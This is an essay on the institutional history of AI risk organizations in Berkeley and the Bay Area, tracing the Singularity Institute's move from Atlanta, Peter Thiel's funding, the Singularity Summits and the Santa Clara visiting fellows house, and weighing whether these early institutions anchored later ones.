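# How early AI risk institutions settled in Berkeley and the San Francisco Bay Area

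## The organizations, the dates and the two questions

Berkeley, California, a university city across the bay from San Francisco, has an unusually dense cluster of organizations that work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). ES and Vaidehi, two members of the local community, listed five of them in a guide for newcomers from the summer of 2022, and described two shared offices near the same train station. The oldest of the five is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in Atlanta in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and to Berkeley around 2010–2011. One explanation of the cluster is that MIRI and its offshoot, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), settled in Berkeley first and others came because they were there.

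### The institute, the blog and the workshops

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty years old, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Joshua Fox explains in *The Singularity Wars* (2013) that "singularity" has several meanings, and that Yudkowsky favored "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that can improve its own design becomes far more intelligent than any person. MIRI, as the institute is now called, says that its goal in 2000 was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that only over the next three years did Yudkowsky come to see a problem in making such a machine share human values. The institute then turned most of its research to that problem, which researchers now call alignment. In a 2001 notice to supporters, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed among the institute's subjects "seed AI", a program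 designed to understand and modify itself, and "Friendly AI", the design of goals that would make such a program benevolent. The institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012. It sold the Summit in December 2012 to Singularity University, a separate Bay Area organization, and took its present name the next month. MIRI explained at the time that it changed its name partly so that people would stop confusing the two organizations.

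Very few people in 2000 worried about the risks of AI, and AI itself had a poor reputation. Fox blamed the "AI winter", a slump in confidence and funding that he placed in the early 1990s. He had worked for a software start-up whose founders included one with a doctorate in computer science and another with a master's degree in AI, yet nobody there used the phrase "artificial intelligence", even inside the company. Yudkowsky published his early plans on mailing lists for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* first mentioned Friendly AI in its third edition, in December 2009. Six months later GiveWell (2010), an organization that evaluates charities for donors, published a post whose author thought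 the risks from AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the discussion, but still did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor. The subject can hardly have been more respectable a decade earlier, when it had almost no university departments or companies of its own for people to gather around.

The institute struggled to find people. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told one of the mailing lists that it needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book about rationality. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, gives a compatible account, in which Yudkowsky tried to teach people Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence), failed, and turned to doing the research himself. When he made less progress than he wanted, he returned to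 teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required. He began teaching them in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, a group blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and continued from February 2009 on LessWrong, his own community blog.

LessWrong helped the Singularity Institute recruit. In its review of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the institute called the blog "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. Fox, who had found the institute's website by chance in 2005 without a blog's help, had doubted that it needed another way to find people. In the comments under his own post, he conceded that the rationality work had done "a much better job of bringing in good people".

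LessWrong's readers began to hold meetups, and some moved into group houses, where unrelated adults live together. The people around the blog, its meetups and the related organizations call themselves the rationalist community, and others call them that too. The community has no clear boundary, and it overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Effective altruist donors later paid for a large part of the work on AI risk. Members of both groups call a city a "hub" when enough of their people and organizations are there that others move to join them.

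CFAR grew out of the Singularity Institute in 2011 and 2012 and took over its teaching of rationality. It runs workshops that aim to help participants avoid known biases, form better mental habits and so make better decisions, according to *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* by Open Philanthropy, one of its funders. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025. CFAR's *Mission* page names Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the founders, and now describes CFAR as "operating mostly remotely".

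### Dates and places

The institute's chronology is the best single record of its founding and move west. A companion, Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, covers CFAR. Notices from the time document the steps in between. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) looked back on a summer in Santa Clara, in the southern Bay Area. In *Bye Bye Benton*, Jasen (2010) invited LessWrong readers to a last party at the house there. MIRI (2013) announced its new office in central Berkeley.

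| Date | Place | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Atlanta, Georgia | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute | Timelines |
| February 2005 | Silicon Valley | The institute moves to the Bay Area | Timelines |
| Summer 2009 | Santa Clara (South Bay) | Fifteen LessWrong readers gather in a large house under the institute's auspices | Salamon |
| November 2010 to 2011 | Berkeley (East Bay) | The Visiting Fellows Program leaves the Santa Clara house for Berkeley | Jasen |
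| July 2011 to May 2012 | Berkeley | CFAR begins as a nonprofit, and its name becomes public | Timelines |
| End of June 2013 | Downtown Berkeley | MIRI and CFAR take a floor of 2030 Addison Street | MIRI |

Some of these dates are less exact than a table suggests, and there is no single day on which the institute moved to Berkeley. When Jasen wrote on 9 November 2010 that the fellows would spend their last month at 3755 Benton Street, he added that nothing about the new place was final. A LessWrong reader who hoped to visit on 9 January 2011 could not find out where the house had gone, and was told in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?* that the program had temporary arrangements while it looked for something more permanent.

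Sources give at least three founding dates for CFAR. Timelines puts the filing of its nonprofit papers in July 2011, CFAR itself gives 2012, and Fox says the institute spun it off in late 2012. The dates probably refer to different events: the filing, the start of work under CFAR's own name, and its separation from the institute.

### Path dependence and the anchoring claim

The table raises two questions. Why did the Singularity Institute and CFAR settle where they did? And did their location bring later organizations, events and recruits to the same place? The anchoring claim is that it did.

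ES and Vaidehi gave a version of it in their guide, attributing the Bay Area's standing as a hub to "founders' effects" because several organizations important to the history of effective altruism had started there or stayed for many years. Readers objected almost at once. One pointed out that of these organizations only CFAR had begun in the Bay Area. GiveWell came from New York, MIRI from Georgia, and LessWrong started as a collaboration between people in different places. If GiveWell and MIRI had moved to be near their donors, the reader suggested, "funders' effects" would be a better name, and ES and Vaidehi added the phrase. A more damaging objection in the thread was that the Bay Area is probably the world's leading center for building AI, so somebody starting from nothing would have good reason to put AI safety organizations there anyway. Another commenter went further and expected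 the Bay Area to have become the main AI hub even without MIRI. The participants stated the disagreement clearly, but none offered evidence about why any particular person or organization had come.

The anchoring claim relies on path dependence, which means that an early choice, even one made for passing reasons, makes the same choice more attractive to those who come later. Suppose four colleagues start eating lunch at a café because one of them is having a shoe repaired next door. The shoe is ready by Friday, but by then a fifth colleague has joined them. The week after, a sixth joins for the company, despite disliking the food. A year later twenty people eat there, and everyone recommends it to a new employee who asks where to have lunch. All twenty eat there because of the shoe repair, although most of them never heard about it.

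Now suppose the café is the only one within ten minutes' walk of the office. Again four people come first and twenty eat there a year later, but the four drew nobody, because the others would have ended up there anyway. A list of who arrived when would look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, one would have to ask the later diners why they came, look at offices with more than one café nearby, or see what happens when the original four try to go somewhere else.

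In the Bay Area, the technology companies, universities and wealthy donors play the part of the nearby office. Under the heading "How did it become a hub?", the Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area* lists the Singularity Institute's arrival in 2005, GiveWell's in 2013 and the announcement in 2016 that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, would follow. This order does little to show why they came, because it would look the same whether each organization drew the next or all of them came for something else.

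This is also why the institute's motives matter to the anchoring claim. If it went to California for advantages that any similar organization would want, those advantages could have drawn the later organizations without the institute's help. If it settled in a particular town for some accidental reason, a cluster in that town is harder to explain without the institute.

Silicon Valley's companies might explain why people concerned about AI live in the Bay Area, but they explain less well why so many chose Berkeley, which is some forty miles from Santa Clara. In 2022, according to ES and Vaidehi, OpenAI, Anthropic, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had offices in San Francisco, while the groups doing technical alignment work clustered in Berkeley. The anchoring claim is therefore easier to defend for Berkeley than for the whole region. Even in Berkeley, though, the University of California is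 a serious alternative explanation, since its campus is a few minutes' walk from the shared offices and it has its own AI safety center.

### What would count for the claim, and what against

The most direct support would be testimony from people who came because the institutions were there, or from founders who chose Berkeley to be near MIRI, CFAR or the people around them. Kaj Sotala posted an interview of this kind on his blog xuenay. In it, Mike, a resident of the Santa Clara house, gave an account of his move that mentions neither a technology job nor a Bay Area university. He recalled meeting Anna Salamon when she proposed a LessWrong meetup in Santa Barbara. The next day she talked to him about existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival. He then went to his graduate physics office, asked for a leave of absence, moved north to help with the visiting fellows for a summer,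 and stayed.

But Mike came to work for the institute, and any employer draws its own staff. The institute also made coming easy. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell (2011) that fellows received room and board and that the whole program cost about $15,000 a month. A free room in Boston might have drawn some of the same people. Testimony from people who came without a job waiting for them, or from founders who could have opened an office anywhere, would be stronger evidence. Path dependence also includes indirect cases, such as someone who moves to Berkeley to live with friends who came for a CFAR workshop, even if that person never thinks about MIRI.

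Arrivals better explained by technology jobs, universities or AI companies would count against the claim. An engineer who took a job at Google and discovered a LessWrong meetup a year later did not come for the meetup. A professor who already taught at Berkeley did not need MIRI as a reason to start a research center there. OpenAI was founded only at the end of 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither can explain why anyone came in 2010, though Google and Stanford might.

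Many people probably had several reasons for moving. For them, the useful question is whether they would still have come if the institute had been in another city, but people don't usually record the answer when they move.

### What each kind of source can show

An organization's announcement establishes the date of a move and the official reasons for it. The organization is writing for supporters, usually after the decision, and has little reason to discuss the places it turned down. MIRI's 2013 notice is typical. It describes the benefits of an office that the staff already occupied and mentions no alternative. A notice written before a move can be more revealing, as Jasen's was, because the writer does not yet know how the move will turn out.

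Chronologies compiled from such notices have the same gaps. The Timelines history of the rationality community ends with a list of what is still missing, including the growth of local meetups and the growth of group houses, "especially in the Bay Area". Counts of these two would be the most useful data for testing the anchoring claim.

Memoirs supply the private motives that announcements leave out. But memoirists write knowing that Berkeley became a hub, so they may present a move that felt like a gamble or a convenience at the time as an obvious step. Sotala's interview with Mike is less prone to this problem because Mike was still living in the house when they spoke, but the people available for interview are the ones who stayed.

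Surveys have the same weakness on a larger scale. Unlike a collection of anecdotes, they can show how many members of a community live in the Bay Area and sometimes how many moved there. But they reach people who still read the blog or the mailing list. They mostly miss people who left in disappointment or who considered Berkeley and went elsewhere, and they entirely miss engineers who already lived in the region and never took an interest.

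Grant records are good evidence of who received money, how much and when, but a funder's reasons for making a grant do not show why grantees lived where they did. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,035,000 over two years for CFAR, chiefly because it believed that the workshops introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their ties to it. That is relevant to how the community grew, but it does not show whether anyone moved as a result. The published page is also a summary by someone other than the staff who investigated the grant, and CFAR's staff reviewed it before it appeared.

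## What institute records say about the move from Atlanta and the Singularity Summits

### The founders in Atlanta

The Singularity Institute started in Atlanta, where it had almost nothing apart from its founders. Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, on the Extropy chat list, where both had taken part for several years, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a Wikipedia article copied to a blog that November. The Extropians were an online group of libertarian transhumanists in the 1990s, as *a double feature on the extropians* explains. Their members included Robin Hanson, later Yudkowsky's co-blogger, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later an adviser to the institute.

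Yudkowsky had only just arrived in Atlanta. On 25 June 2000, a month before the institute's founding, another subscriber to a mailing list wondered how the big city would change him. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Will Atlanta change Eliezer?*, answered that he had come from Chicago, which he described as much like Atlanta. Van Sickle (2000), who had left Georgia four years earlier, recommended a bookstore in the same thread. About the only transhumanism he knew of in the area was a nanotechnology interest group at Georgia Tech and "one or two cryonicists", people who want their bodies frozen after death in the hope of later revival.

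In his message Yudkowsky gave no reason for the move. The Atkinses are the likeliest one, given how little else Atlanta offered a transhumanist, but that is an inference from the order of events. The legal tie is clearer. The institute's own website, which Timelines quotes, gave 27 July 2000 as the date of incorporation and placed the institute under Georgia's nonprofit code. (The Wikipedia article has 22 July. The institute's own statement about its papers is probably the better guide.)

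Over the next four years the institute formed few ties to Atlanta. The Wikipedia article described it as existing mainly online. Its second researcher, Michael Wilson, was a British software engineer, and a supporter set up a Canadian branch in 2004 so that donors there could claim tax relief. Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. In the first issue of the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) invited volunteers to a weekly meeting in an internet chat room. The bulletin gave a telephone number with an Atlanta area code for the institute and one with a Missouri area code for Emerson, which suggests that even the director did not work in Atlanta.

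The same bulletin shows how little money the institute had. The gifts it listed for March and April 2004 total about $9,000, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans. Three of the five regular donors gave $10 a month. Emerson wanted people to match $10,000 in donations towards what he called a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky, and the first pledge was for $2,000. The campaign that followed, from July to October, raised $35,000. The institute intended to build the world's first artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason across all subjects as people do. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and Emerson called finding more a top priority.

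An organization in this position could move cheaply. It had no laboratory, no local university partner and hardly any staff to relocate.

### Futurists in Palo Alto

The institute's most regular offline contacts were already in the Bay Area. The Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organization concerned mainly with nanotechnology, held gatherings for its supporters. In May 2000, before he had an institute, Yudkowsky "rushed out" a new version of his essay *Coding a Transhuman AI* in time for one of them, according to Timelines. At the spring 2001 gathering, a special interest group met to discuss the singularity. That June the institute published guidelines on Friendly AI, which the Wikipedia article compares to Foresight's guidelines on the safety of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky spoke at the 2003 gathering on "Foundations of Order", presenting self-improving AI as a new source of order, different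 from both emergence and biological evolution.

By 2004 the links were also personal. That October, Bostrom and Christine Peterson, Foresight's vice president for policy, became the first two members of the institute's advisory board. Before joining the institute, Emerson had helped organize the first Accelerating Change Conference at Stanford with the futurist John Smart, so he knew the audience for such events around Palo Alto.

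This makes the Bay Area a natural destination, though the institute also found listeners elsewhere. A volunteer spoke at a transhumanist conference at Yale in 2003, and the institute sponsored the next one, in Toronto. Foresight's influence on the decision to move is plausible but undocumented, and the institute's notice of the move does not mention Foresight.

### The move of February 2005

Timelines gives 2 February 2005 as the date of the Singularity Institute's move to California. The move consisted of Emerson settling in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara, neighboring cities in the South Bay. Michael Anissimov, who handled advocacy, followed them in August, moving to Santa Clara and starting to work for the institute full-time.

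The institute announced the move on its news page, which the Alignment Forum quotes. It wrote that being in Silicon Valley should help it "stay in better contact with donors, and cultivate team members and additional collaborators". Someone probably wrote or revised the notice some time after Yudkowsky arrived, because it describes him as having been in the area "since February". It is still the institute's earliest surviving explanation of the move. The Wikipedia article, copied nine months after the move, gives a compatible reason, that "dozens" of the institute's donors and supporters lived nearby. The article praises the institute so warmly that a supporter may well have written it, which makes it weak independent confirmation.

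In both texts, the donors were in the Bay Area before the institute was. The reader who proposed "funders' effects" as a better name for the Bay Area's history was therefore right about MIRI, at least as far as its stated motives go. This counts against the anchoring claim at the scale of the region, because the institute moved to where people who cared about the singularity already lived.

But a research center with university funding, or a charity with no interest in transhumanism, would have gained little from being near those supporters, who were several dozen readers of the Extropy list. The notice mentions neither Stanford nor Google. The motives of 2005 are therefore a good explanation for the arrival of one more futurist nonprofit, but a weaker one for the arrival of organizations with different donors a decade later. They do not explain the choice of Berkeley, since the institute's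 three employees all lived at the other end of the bay.

MIRI dates its turn to the risks of AI to between 2000 and 2003, before its move to Silicon Valley in 2005. Wikipedia's current article on MIRI connects the move with this change of purpose, but the documents fit MIRI's dates better. Yudkowsky published the book-length *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. In the May 2004 bulletin, Emerson described a policy of starting no project that might threaten humanity's existence until the institute had proof that the result would be good for everyone. Wikipedia's earlier accounts of the move do not make the connection. The 2005 version mentions only the donors, and an April 2011 copy, *Singularity Institute* (2011), records the relocation without a reason. A later editor probably joined two facts from different years.

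The institute brought the idea of AI risk with it to California, so the region can't claim credit for the idea. After the move, the institute became more interested in gathering people. Timelines reports that the institute's tax forms for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI, and that from 2007 it added the aim of fostering a research community.

The institute had hoped the move would help it find donors and team members, but team members took much longer to find. In early 2011, six years after the move, the institute's staff described themselves as still laying the groundwork for a project to build Friendly AI. Being near Silicon Valley's programmers had evidently not been enough to build a team, and by then LessWrong, which people could read from anywhere, had become an important recruiting channel.

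### Thiel's money

The most important donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran a hedge fund in San Francisco. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he matched gifts to the institute up to $100,000, and donors reached the limit. He joined its board of advisers on 13 February 2006. His contribution alone was almost three times what the institute had raised in its 2004 campaign. Timelines treats it as the start of support from him, and later his foundation, that lasted until 2015.

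Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell obtained figures for a later year when he interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. They told him that it had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was between 36 and 50 percent of the total. Thiel's share was probably towards the lower end of that range, because Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, later wrote to Karnofsky that gross receipts had been $631,794 in 2009 and would be higher for 2010. If the $250,000 was Thiel's gift for 2010, it was less than 40 percent of that year's receipts, which would also include income from tickets to the institute's conference. The gift equalled about half of the institute's annual spending, which the staff put at around $500,000.

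The matching campaign began ten and a half months after Yudkowsky and Emerson reached California. Unless Thiel had promised money privately, the institute did not move because he was already its chief backer. The dates do not show whether he gave because it had moved. He might have met Emerson through acquaintances in Silicon Valley, in which case the move helped. He might equally have found Yudkowsky's essays online, or heard of the institute from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had joined its advisory board while it was still in Atlanta.

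Thiel explained why he gave to the institute in *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview that Reason's science correspondent, Ronald Bailey, conducted in September 2007. He considered the institute's people very smart and their problem important. As a philanthropist, he funded work that would benefit everybody but that no market would support. Such work had a horizon of twenty to forty years, which was too long for a company, and it was too unconventional for governments and universities. None of these reasons depends on where the work takes place. But Bailey did not ask about location, and a donor may sincerely give such reasons for supporting a group that he knows only because its director lives half an hour away.

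### The argument over leaving Silicon Valley

While GiveWell was still in New York, readers of LessWrong argued about whether the institute should keep paying Silicon Valley prices. One saw no compelling reason for it to be in one of the most expensive places in the world. Another answered that the area was the center of the world's technology industry, and that nowhere else had so many potential donors, critics and employees interested in the subject. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had moved from St. Petersburg, Florida, to San Francisco for the same reasons, and the second reader had at first disliked the expense of that move.

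The disagreement was mainly about donors like Thiel. Defenders of Silicon Valley thought he would never have backed a group in Atlanta. Their opponents replied that donors can fly and use the internet. One defender answered that staff had to see collaborators, donors, board members and journalists constantly, and that the fares, lost hours and jet lag would cancel out the savings on rent.

Karnofsky's notes allow a rough estimate of the money at stake in the dispute. The four full-time salaries he recorded add up to $226,000 a year, and the program that housed visiting fellows cost about $180,000. If moving to a cheaper city had cut both by a quarter, the institute would have saved about $100,000 a year. That assumption is generous, because salaries rarely fall as fast as rents. Losing Thiel would have cost the institute $250,000. On these figures, staying made more financial sense if the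 institute thought a move carried more than about a 40 percent chance of losing him. This estimate leaves out fares and every other donor.

Thiel's other gifts suggest that he was unlikely to lose interest in a group because it was far away. In 2006 he pledged up to $3.5 million in matching funds to the Methuselah Foundation, an anti-aging charity based in Virginia, many times what he had given the institute by then. His early investment in Facebook is weak evidence either way, because the company had already moved from Massachusetts to California in 2004.

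The case of Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, supports both sides. He became one of the institute's main donors without living in California. But the staff told Karnofsky that before he gave, he spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and found no one. He went there because the people he wanted to question were there, most of them presumably for reasons unconnected with the institute.

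Edwin Evans, who gave the $7,000 in the spring of 2004, made his first large gifts when the institute had an Atlanta telephone number. He was still giving at the end of 2010, when he and Tallinn offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. The institute could clearly raise some money from a distance, though the move may have helped it keep such donors and find richer ones. The defenders of Silicon Valley were probably right that leaving was risky, but overconfident in claiming that Thiel's support had depended on the institute's location.

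### Seven Summits in two regions

The Singularity Summit was the institute's largest public activity in these years and is the best early test of whether the institute's location determined where events took place. Timelines gives the dates and cities of the Summits, except the city of the last one, which took place in San Francisco.

| Date | City | Host | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program | Free; the institute is a co-sponsor |
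| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Singularity Institute | Palace of Fine Arts; 17 speakers |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Singularity Institute | Montgomery Theater |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | Singularity Institute | First Summit outside California |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Singularity Institute | First with Willey as executive producer |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Singularity Institute | Second Summit outside California |
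| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Singularity Institute | Last before the sale |

The first Summit owed a great deal to its location at Stanford. In *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded the press release to the Extropy list a month beforehand and urged readers to hurry because seats were going fast. A Stanford academic program on language, information and intelligence hosted the event, and its sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund and a student transhumanist club that two freshmen had started in 2004. Thiel and Emerson moderated. The speakers included Peterson and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, both from the Foresight circle; John Smart, who had organized the earlier Stanford conference with Emerson; and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory.

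The institute probably could not have assembled this event in its second year in Atlanta. The list of speakers gives a fair picture of what the Bay Area already had in 2006, though Bostrom came from Oxford and the environmental writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine, through a device that projected a life-size image of him. The institute brought a futurist society, a hedge fund, a university program and a student club into the same auditorium, and put Yudkowsky on stage beside people far better known than he was.

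*The Singularity Summit 2007* (Modha, 2007) passed on a notice in which the institute described the second Summit as a debate about "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence". Thiel opened the Summit with a party at his house in San Francisco, where Bailey counted perhaps a hundred guests from the technology world. Dharmendra Modha, a researcher at IBM's Almaden laboratory in San Jose, spoke at the Summit a year later.

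By 2008 the Summit's stated purpose had grown vaguer. According to the press release *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (Fox, 2008), the Summit existed to "build a visionary community" around long-term issues that might transform the world, and it drew visionaries to the Bay Area every year. Some of that year's speakers did come from far away, including Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and two other scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Others worked locally. Foresight was again a partner.

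Emerson departed in early 2009, Michael Vassar became president in February, and that October the Summit moved to New York while the institute stayed in California. The conference returned to San Francisco in 2010 and went back to New York in 2011. Timelines does not explain the alternation, and the change of leadership may have had nothing to do with it. Twice within three years, a small nonprofit held its main event 2,500 miles from its staff. A conference of this kind needed a hall, some famous speakers and a large city, but it did not have to be near the institute's office.

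The Summits are mixed evidence. Five of the seven took place in the Bay Area, and the institute's presence is the obvious reason they began there. But the other two were in New York, which shows that the institute could change the location from year to year. Timelines gives no attendance figures, so we can't tell from it whether New York drew smaller crowds or just different ones.

Attending a Summit did not commit anyone to California. In June 2010 GiveWell, then still in New York, published a post declining to recommend the institute. Its author planned to attend that year's Summit in San Francisco and encouraged interested readers to go too. The trip is evidence that the Summit could bring a skeptical outsider across the country for a weekend, but it explains little about GiveWell's own move to San Francisco two and a half years later. Other people who met through the Summits went home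 and built organizations there, and the conference played a part in the origins of DeepMind in London and the Future of Life Institute in the Boston area.

The institute gained mostly reputation from the Summit. Joshua Fox, in *The Singularity Wars*, called it the institute's "premier PR mechanism" because well-known people lent the institute some of their standing by agreeing to appear, whether or not they shared its views. Karnofsky had made a similar point more critically, telling the staff in 2011 that many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few explicitly endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. Tallinn called the Summit valuable in written answers published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), though he admitted that he knew little about the institute's research. The first Summit was free, but by early 2011 the staff described the event as slightly profitable.

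A famous name on a program or letterhead from this period is weak evidence that the person belonged to any community, let alone one in a particular city. The 2008 release credits Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the Summit, and Kurzweil was nominally on the institute's board for several years. But a commenter under Fox's post, who had gone through the board minutes, found that Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and that for most of that time Kurzweil did not know he was a member.

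### The sale to Singularity University

Fox also thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute. Speakers talked about whatever technology interested them, and even the institute's own representatives often strayed from the intelligence explosion to rationality and scientific method. One of his readers had found it bizarre to give speaking slots to people who disagreed with the institute. The Summit's natural owner was Singularity University, which Kurzweil had helped found. It taught executives and students about fast-moving technologies from a campus at Moffett Field, a few miles from the institute's first homes in the South Bay.

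Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December 2012. It acquired the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the internet address singularity.org, and the institute agreed to help produce some later Summits. The announcement does not give a price. It credits only Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the Summit and omits Emerson, whom the 2008 release had listed first.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director a year earlier, explained the decision to supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). He wrote that the institute had spent twelve years mainly building a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programs, to gather supporters and a pool of possible researchers. That pool was now large enough to hire from if the institute could find the money, so he declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research".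 Most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a team that would work on Friendly AI.

Muehlhauser wrote this during a matching fundraising campaign, and "movement-building" makes years in which the institute had often changed direction sound more orderly than they were. The newsletter also describes the kind of event that was to replace the Summit. In November, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Barasz, a Google employee, had spent a week on a mathematical problem at the institute's headquarters in Berkeley. They estimated that their result would fill one to three papers. The workshop was partly a test of how large such a team should be.

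The institute's location mattered for a week of mathematics with four people in a way it never had for the Summit. The Summit had been the institute's main event, and in two of its last four years it was held on the other side of the country. The few researchers the institute now invited came to the building where its staff worked, and it might want to hire them.

Singularity University did not continue the Summit in its original form. According to Timelines, EA Global, the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, inherited some of its characteristics. The clearest link between the two is Amy Willey, later Amy Willey Labenz, who produced the Summits from 2010 to 2012 and later organized EA Global in some years. She had joined the institute as an intern in September 2009 and uncovered the theft of $118,803 from its accounts that November. She left around the time of the sale.

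## What recruits' accounts say about the Santa Clara house and the move to Berkeley

Guests at the Singularity Institute's house in Santa Clara, many of them LessWrong readers, stayed for weeks or months, while most people who came to a Singularity Summit went home after a day or two.

The house program grew out of a summer internship. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, dates the first interns to 2008 and the Visiting Fellows Program to 2009. Fifteen readers gathered in the summer of 2009, and that December Anna Salamon, who managed the program, invited applications for any time of year. The institute's call for summer 2010 offered stays of one week to three months.

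### How a reader became a resident

Mike Blume, the physics student who took leave from his graduate program in Santa Barbara, gave the fullest account of the steps. Kaj Sotala, himself a visiting fellow, interviewed him in about May 2010 and published the conversation in *Travel diary, days 38-47* on his blog, xuenay. Blume's roommate had recommended a web comic that mentioned Reddit, a link-sharing site where people were linking to Yudkowsky's articles on human reasoning. Blume still considered himself a Christian and found the articles on self-deception very uncomfortable, but he kept reading. When Yudkowsky started LessWrong, Blume began posting there, mostly questions, such as how to bring up rationalist children. He became one of the site's higher-ranked authors while knowing only vaguely that Yudkowsky worked on AI.

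Up to this point, Blume could have lived anywhere with an internet connection. Then Salamon came through Santa Barbara with a colleague, Steve Rayhawk. The argument that persuaded Blume to take leave was that, with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome was worth as much as saving millions of people for certain.

Readers who did not meet Salamon could apply by email. She asked them to explain why they were interested and what skills they had, with some evidence, and to suggest projects if they liked. She wanted people who got things done, took rationality seriously and cared about reducing existential risk. She listed many other advantages, including brilliance at mathematics, legal training, extraversion and any difference from the typical LessWrong reader. Thomas McCabe, writing from Yale's mathematics department, forwarded the call to SL4, one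 of the older transhumanist mailing lists.

Salamon worried most that good candidates would not write. Several capable people had already held back because they doubted they were good enough, so she told readers to apply and "let us be the one to say 'no'". A software developer from Sweden who had come in 2009 commented that not being good enough had been his biggest fear beforehand. An eighteen-year-old high school dropout asked which skills to learn to be useful one day. Salamon replied that anyone serious about the subject should email her, because people seemed to choose better when they talked their plans over with others.

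The institute offered room and board, and airfare for those who needed it, but no stipend. One reader pointed out that a month without pay would be hard to manage. The terms suited students, people between jobs and employees with long vacations, so they probably affected who came as much as Salamon's list did.

Another reader asked why an institute that wanted to build Friendly AI was recruiting amateurs from a blog when it could approach people at Google, Intel and IBM. Google and Intel had their headquarters within a few miles of the house, but the institute was paying to fly in the blog's readers. This makes it harder to attribute the institute's growth to Silicon Valley's programmers.

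Local readers could visit the house more easily. *Bay Area Meetup Saturday 6/12* (2010) invited them there for an evening with "the usual set of people" and some newly arrived fellows. One reader asked to attend by robot, if someone could drive it from the airport, and was told yes, though the robot's owner doubted that the software would be ready in time.

### Life at 3755 Benton Street

When Blume arrived, the house had one car with a manual gearbox, and only Salamon could drive it. Blume got his license at twenty-four to help. He also looked after the computers and set up a private copy of LessWrong where residents could discuss their projects. People cooked for ten at a time and talked at all hours. They did not always do the dishes, but Blume told xuenay that he would definitely choose this over living alone.

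Fellows mostly picked their own work. The projects suggested in Salamon's call were research on decision theory (how a rational agent should choose), papers on the risks of AI, a forecasting website, and improvements to LessWrong and its wiki. Sotala struggled somewhat with the lack of structure at first but grew to prefer it. By the time he interviewed Blume, the house had a points system to indicate which projects were most valuable.

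Two people who had been close to the program argued in 2012 about its purpose. One remembered it as a way to sort newcomers into useful roles, including those of the existing managers, who wished someone better would take over. The other thought this was hindsight, because fellows had earned points for conference papers, votes on their LessWrong posts, cleaning the house and giving rides, but none for improving the organization. The second account is more convincing because it relies on a rule in force at the time.

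If that memory of the points is right, the program rewarded fellows for writing the kind of material that had attracted them. A visitor who spent two weeks there in 2010 wrote a LessWrong post while staying at the house, and attributed this to living with people who thought such writing was worthwhile. New posts could then reach other potential recruits. This helps explain how the institute kept finding people, but does little to explain why they gathered in California, since fellows could have written the same posts in a house in Ohio.

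The residents did think being together mattered. A former summer intern who had returned as a volunteer found conversation in the house much more educational and motivating than following the ideas online. Yudkowsky, who took no part in running the program, came to the house one Monday because he was stuck on his book about rationality and wanted people to watch him write. He then asked Sotala to come to his home, and broke his daily record for words written while Sotala was there. Sotala agreed to go back the following week.

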